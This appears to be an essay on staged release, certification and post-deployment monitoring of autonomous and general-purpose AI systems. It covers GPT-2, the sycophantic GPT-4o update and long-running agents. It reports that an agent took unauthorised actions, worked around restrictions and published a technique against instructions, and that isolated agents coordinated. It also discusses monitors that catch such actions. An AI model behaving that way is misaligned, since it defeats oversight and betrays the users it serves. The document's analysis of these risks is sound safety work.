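In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2023), Georgios Bakirtzis, David Danks and colleagues proposed that regulators approve particular uses in particular contexts, such as carrying passengers on city streets by day, and revise those approvals as evidence arrives, rather than declare a system safe once and for all. Danks and the philosopher Alex London had earlier compared this approach to the phased approval of new drugs.

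California's order of November 11 works much like this. The DMV withdrew permission for one context, freeways, and left the others in place. The April rules would allow it to reopen freeways with limits on hours, weather, area or number of cars. This approach is more flexible than a single test before release, and unlike learning in service, it gives the decision to someone other than the operator.

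Limiting a permit to certain contexts works only if the car can detect when it has left them. A permit that allows freeway driving except through construction zones won't keep a car out of a construction zone it can't recognise. Waymo's November 6 change was meant to avoid closures, but three cars entered closed lanes three days later. Regulators should therefore define contexts by things they can check from outside the car, such as the road, the hour and the state's list of planned closures, though that list may not include emergency closures.

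Dynamic certification could also miss system-wide effects if it considers only what a single car is doing and where. A regulator can avoid this by treating the number of cars as part of the context. A permit for 40 cars around a stadium would then not cover 400, however well the first 40 had performed.

For Waymo's freeway service, the DMV could start with cars that have a driver ready to take over, and require them to handle several hundred different closures without a mistake. It could then allow driverless cars during the day on freeways with no planned roadwork, and at night only after the daytime driving had gone well for several months. If a car entered a closed lane, the service would return to the previous stage, and Waymo would have to report the entry within a day, even if there was no crash.

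## Staged release and monitoring of general-purpose AI, 2019–2026

Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose AI model, whereas a permit for a driverless taxi can name the roads and hours it covers. The same language model may draft emails, write software and advise someone on a divorce. Its developer can still release it in stages, as OpenAI tried in 2019.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

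In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first and released the others over the next nine months, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Larger versions, with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), generally wrote better text. The last column shows how credible people found that text in a Cornell University survey that OpenAI published with the final version.

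| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

These stages limited the model's capabilities but not the number of people who could use it. Anyone could download a published version and run it on their own computer, where OpenAI could not see what they did with it. OpenAI therefore watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It also gave four research institutions access to the larger versions so they could study misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text.

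OpenAI found people on the forums discussing misuse but nobody writing code for it. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full model. The lack of code on the forums is reasonable evidence about amateurs, who often plan in public, but it is little evidence about skilled criminals or governments, which Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged were hard to observe.

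OpenAI also treated the small rise in credibility between the last two versions, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the largest. But part of its original concern was that GPT-2 would make disinformation cheaper to produce. A survey in which people rate one text at a time cannot measure the effect of thousands of people publishing such texts every day.

Detecting machine-written text was another problem that grew with scale. OpenAI's detector identified about 95 percent of the full model's texts. Suppose, hypothetically, that it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing and that 1 percent of all texts were machine-written. Out of 10,000 texts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six flagged texts would be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector might need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.

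### Objections to the staged release

Many academics who worked on language models disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. They accused the company of doing it for publicity, according to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*.

Other critics thought the delay would achieve little. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who helped build a copy, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to be very useful, but said it might set a precedent. Both comments appear in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

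In the thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which examines the episode, Shevlane points out that the plan relied on other laboratories not publishing their own versions. It also relied heavily on OpenAI's own monitoring. Many outside researchers thought they could help assess the risks by studying the model, but OpenAI prioritized keeping it from spreading.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access to a model. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the company would shut them out of the next release. The model could still leak, however, and that risk grows with the number of people who have a copy.

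OpenAI said in August that misuse of the third version, or a finding by one of its partners, could change its plan to release the fourth. It did not say how much misuse would be enough, so outsiders could not check whether that threshold had been reached. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI continued with its plan partly to complete its test of staged release. Nobody can tell whether staging prevented any harm, because there is no comparable case in which a company released all four versions at once.

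### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls or rents, so it can observe how people use the chatbot and replace the underlying model for everyone at once. In April 2025, this allowed it to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

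A change in training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Rushby's warning that parts can work in pairs but fail in combination applies here too.

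Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company decided that the users' reaction outweighed the testers' doubts.

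The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had measured whether users liked the updated model's answers, but not whether the answers were good for them. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would only have shown more precisely that users liked the update. Interference between the two groups was not the main problem either, since one person's flattering answers do not directly change the answers another person gets.

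### Why the tests missed it

A tester with one copy of the model and the right questions could have found the sycophancy, because it wasn't rare and didn't depend on the number of users. It was therefore not a system-wide effect by the definition used for traffic. Its consequences for a large population are harder to test, and three of the four reasons why tests miss an effect apply to them.

Short tests can miss slow changes in how people use a system. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later added that people were using the chatbot for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A person may like an answer at first but regret following it months later, after an A/B test has ended.

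Serious harm may also be too rare for a small test to detect. Suppose the update led one user in 100,000 to make a dangerous decision each week (the rate is invented). A one-week trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90 percent chance of including no such case. ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would make about 5,000 such decisions a week. The users and OpenAI might both fail to connect those decisions with the update.

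Finally, the update exposed all users to the same fault at once, whereas human advisers who flatter their clients start doing so at different times.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality could now block a launch, even if an A/B test looked good. It began adding evaluations for sycophancy and planned an optional "alpha" stage, in which volunteers would try some updates and comment on them before release. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

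The sycophancy evaluations address the specific gap. The volunteers may be less useful, since people who sign up to test a chatbot probably know more about its faults than people who turn to it for advice. Giving more weight to testers' doubts would have helped in April, but OpenAI did not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If such doubts are common, blocking every update that raises them would also stop many improvements.

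A less drastic rule would hold a doubtful update at a small share of users until someone has measured the suspected problem. At 1 percent, the April update would still have reached about 5 million of the 500 million weekly users, but the rest would have kept the old version. OpenAI might not have noticed the problem even then, because its earlier small test had not shown one. It would have needed to read conversations or ask users about the advice they got, as well as count their ratings, to detect it.

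### What monitoring can collect

A company that hosts a model can collect far more than ratings, but some effects can be seen only by combining records from several companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the information into three kinds.

| Information | Examples | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | Number of users, use by industry and region, minutes of downtime | Companies that host models |
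| Application usage | Purpose of requests, access to tools such as a web browser | Developers of applications |
| Impacts and incidents | Harmful events, near misses, changes in employment or income | Incident reports, surveys and public statistics |

Recruitment shows why the three belong together. Stein and colleagues warn that discrimination may become correlated if many companies screen job applications with the same few AI systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in 10 million. If all ten use one model that judges a person the same way each time, the chance is 20 percent. Each employer has the same error rate in both cases, so none would notice a difference in its own records. A regulator could detect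 it by combining data on which models employers use with a survey of people looking for work.

Downtime records could reveal a common-cause failure. For example, a hospital and a pharmacy may buy software from different companies without knowing that both products depend on the same model host. Stein and colleagues compare this to payment services such as Visa, whose uptime Britain's financial regulator monitors.

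Some argue that governments should collect monitoring data because companies have little incentive to share it. A voluntary scheme is quicker to set up, but the companies that join may not be typical. The EU's AI Act already requires some monitoring after release and documentation of serious incidents. Collecting more would raise problems of privacy, cost and commercial secrecy. Some use would still go unmonitored, because people can run models with published weights (the trained parameters) on their own hardware, as they could with GPT-2.

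### Studying conversations without reading them all

Users put personal information into their requests, so an AI company cannot publish its raw logs. Anthropic has built a tool called Clio that aggregates information about how people use the company's models. Rao, Keller and colleagues discuss the tool's limits in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

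Protecting users' privacy limits how much detail a monitoring tool can report. If a tool reported only topics that at least 1,000 people had raised, for example, it would be hard to identify anyone from the results, but a problem affecting 300 people would not appear. Clio's developers also caution that they cannot be sure what a user intends, that patterns among their users may not hold for other AI systems, and that chat data do not directly show a system's full effects on society. A log might record a thousand requests for help with job applications, but not whether any of those applicants were hired or who was passed over as a result.

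For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories: a system's functions, infrastructure, interactions with people, security, compliance with rules and large-scale impacts. They found no settled standards for what to measure or how. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. For example, thumbs-up ratings became a worse guide to quality when OpenAI trained its model to earn them.

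Large-scale impacts are especially hard to capture with incident reports. One paper in the review raises the question of how a reporting system can record harm that is spread across thousands of people and that no individual may be able to observe. The same problem arises when commuters each lose a few seconds because of route advice given to other people.

The NIST report covers measurements of an AI system and the components it works with directly. It leaves out social indicators and broad economic trends to keep the task manageable. This scope is sensible for engineers who need to know whether their product works, but a government would need the wider measurements to learn whether the product had affected people who don't use it.

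### Gains that wider adoption cancels

An AI system can benefit its users in a pilot and lose that benefit at full adoption. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), *Position*, gives driverless cars as one example, citing an estimate that automation reduces a car's operating emissions by 21 percent on average. But researchers who include manufacturing, induced travel and new infrastructure estimate that driverless electric cars may cause about 8 percent more greenhouse gas emissions than electric cars with drivers. The 8 percent figure is uncertain because estimates of induced travel range from 2 to 47 percent per household.

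Competition for jobs can cancel a benefit even more completely. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and an AI model improves an application enough to double a person's chance relative to someone without it (invented numbers once more). At adoption share p, the approximate chances of getting a job are

Users: 20% / (1 + p)

Others: 10% / (1 + p)

In a 1 percent pilot, users have a 19.8 percent chance of getting a job and other applicants have a 9.9 percent chance, so the model seems to double people's prospects. At full adoption, everyone has a 10 percent chance, as they did before, because there are still only 100 jobs. The model does not change total employment at any level of adoption. If applicants pay for the service, they are worse off on average.

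Weidinger and colleagues propose three layers of evaluation that would separate these findings. A capability test could show that the model writes better applications, and a study of human interaction could show that its users get more interviews. Only an evaluation of systemic impact would count the available jobs and include applicants who did not use the model. A company could attempt one by randomising which towns get access to the model, but many people apply for jobs outside their own town.

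Some uses of AI are not competitive in this way. If a model helps a person understand a medical letter, the help is just as useful to them when their neighbour has it too. A pilot is therefore much more informative about these uses than about competitive ones, and a single forecast for a general-purpose model would hide that difference.

### Agents that work for hours

An AI agent is a model that takes actions on a computer, such as running programs and editing files, to complete a task. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a limited number of its staff used an agent built to work by itself for very long periods. The agent took actions its users had not authorised and sometimes worked around technical restrictions. Existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access.

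Longer tasks give an agent more chances to do something unwanted. If each action has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being unwanted, a 50-action task has a 0.5 percent chance of including at least one unwanted action, while a 5,000-action task has a 39 percent chance. Assuming independence may understate the risk, because this model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

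Checking each action separately was also insufficient, because a series of actions that each looked acceptable could lead to a result that no user would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole sequence and can pause the work and alert the user. The company also built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, then restored access for limited internal use.

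To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This shows progress on known problems but is weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI had used the same kinds of incident to design the safeguards. It also did not publish the number of cases. In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

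The monitor's usefulness also depends on how people respond to it. After an alert, the user can let the agent continue, and if most alerts are false, users may get into the habit of doing so. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often, but each adjustment changes the system OpenAI tested, much as a software update changes a driverless car.

Testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated. Staged deployments should therefore also limit the number of agents running at once. A developer could test one agent, then ten, then a hundred in the same closed environment, much as engineers test a line of cars to find instability that does not appear when only one car follows another.

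In September 2026, OpenAI also began with a limited release of GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A stage of a few days can reveal an obvious fault, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, but not a change in how people work. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), there is no standard length for a stage, but substantial research on a system's effects on people generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

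### Easy to withdraw, hard to measure

A company that hosts an AI model can withdraw it faster than a city can undo most changes to its traffic. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a family that has moved farther from work because of driverless cars cannot easily move back. It is therefore reasonable to learn more about hosted models from actual use, as long as somebody is watching for the right effects.

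A company can withdraw a model only while it controls the model. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 from people who had downloaded it. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Even when a company keeps control of a model, it cannot always undo what the model has done. During OpenAI's internal trial, the long-running agent published a technique on a public site, although its users had told it to share results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen the technique and used it in their own work.

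Traffic researchers agree on a city's average travel time as a measure. General-purpose AI has no equivalent, because the same model affects job applicants, patients and programmers in different ways. Adding up the time its users save would count a successful applicant's gain but ignore the person who lost the job to them.

Governments could instead choose a separate measure for each important use and start tracking it before adoption is widespread. For recruitment, this might be the share of qualified applicants whom every employer rejects. For a hospital, it might be the waiting time of all patients, including those whose doctors do not use AI. These figures also change for other reasons, so a before-and-after comparison would need places that adopt the system at different times, and there are none when an update reaches every user in two days.
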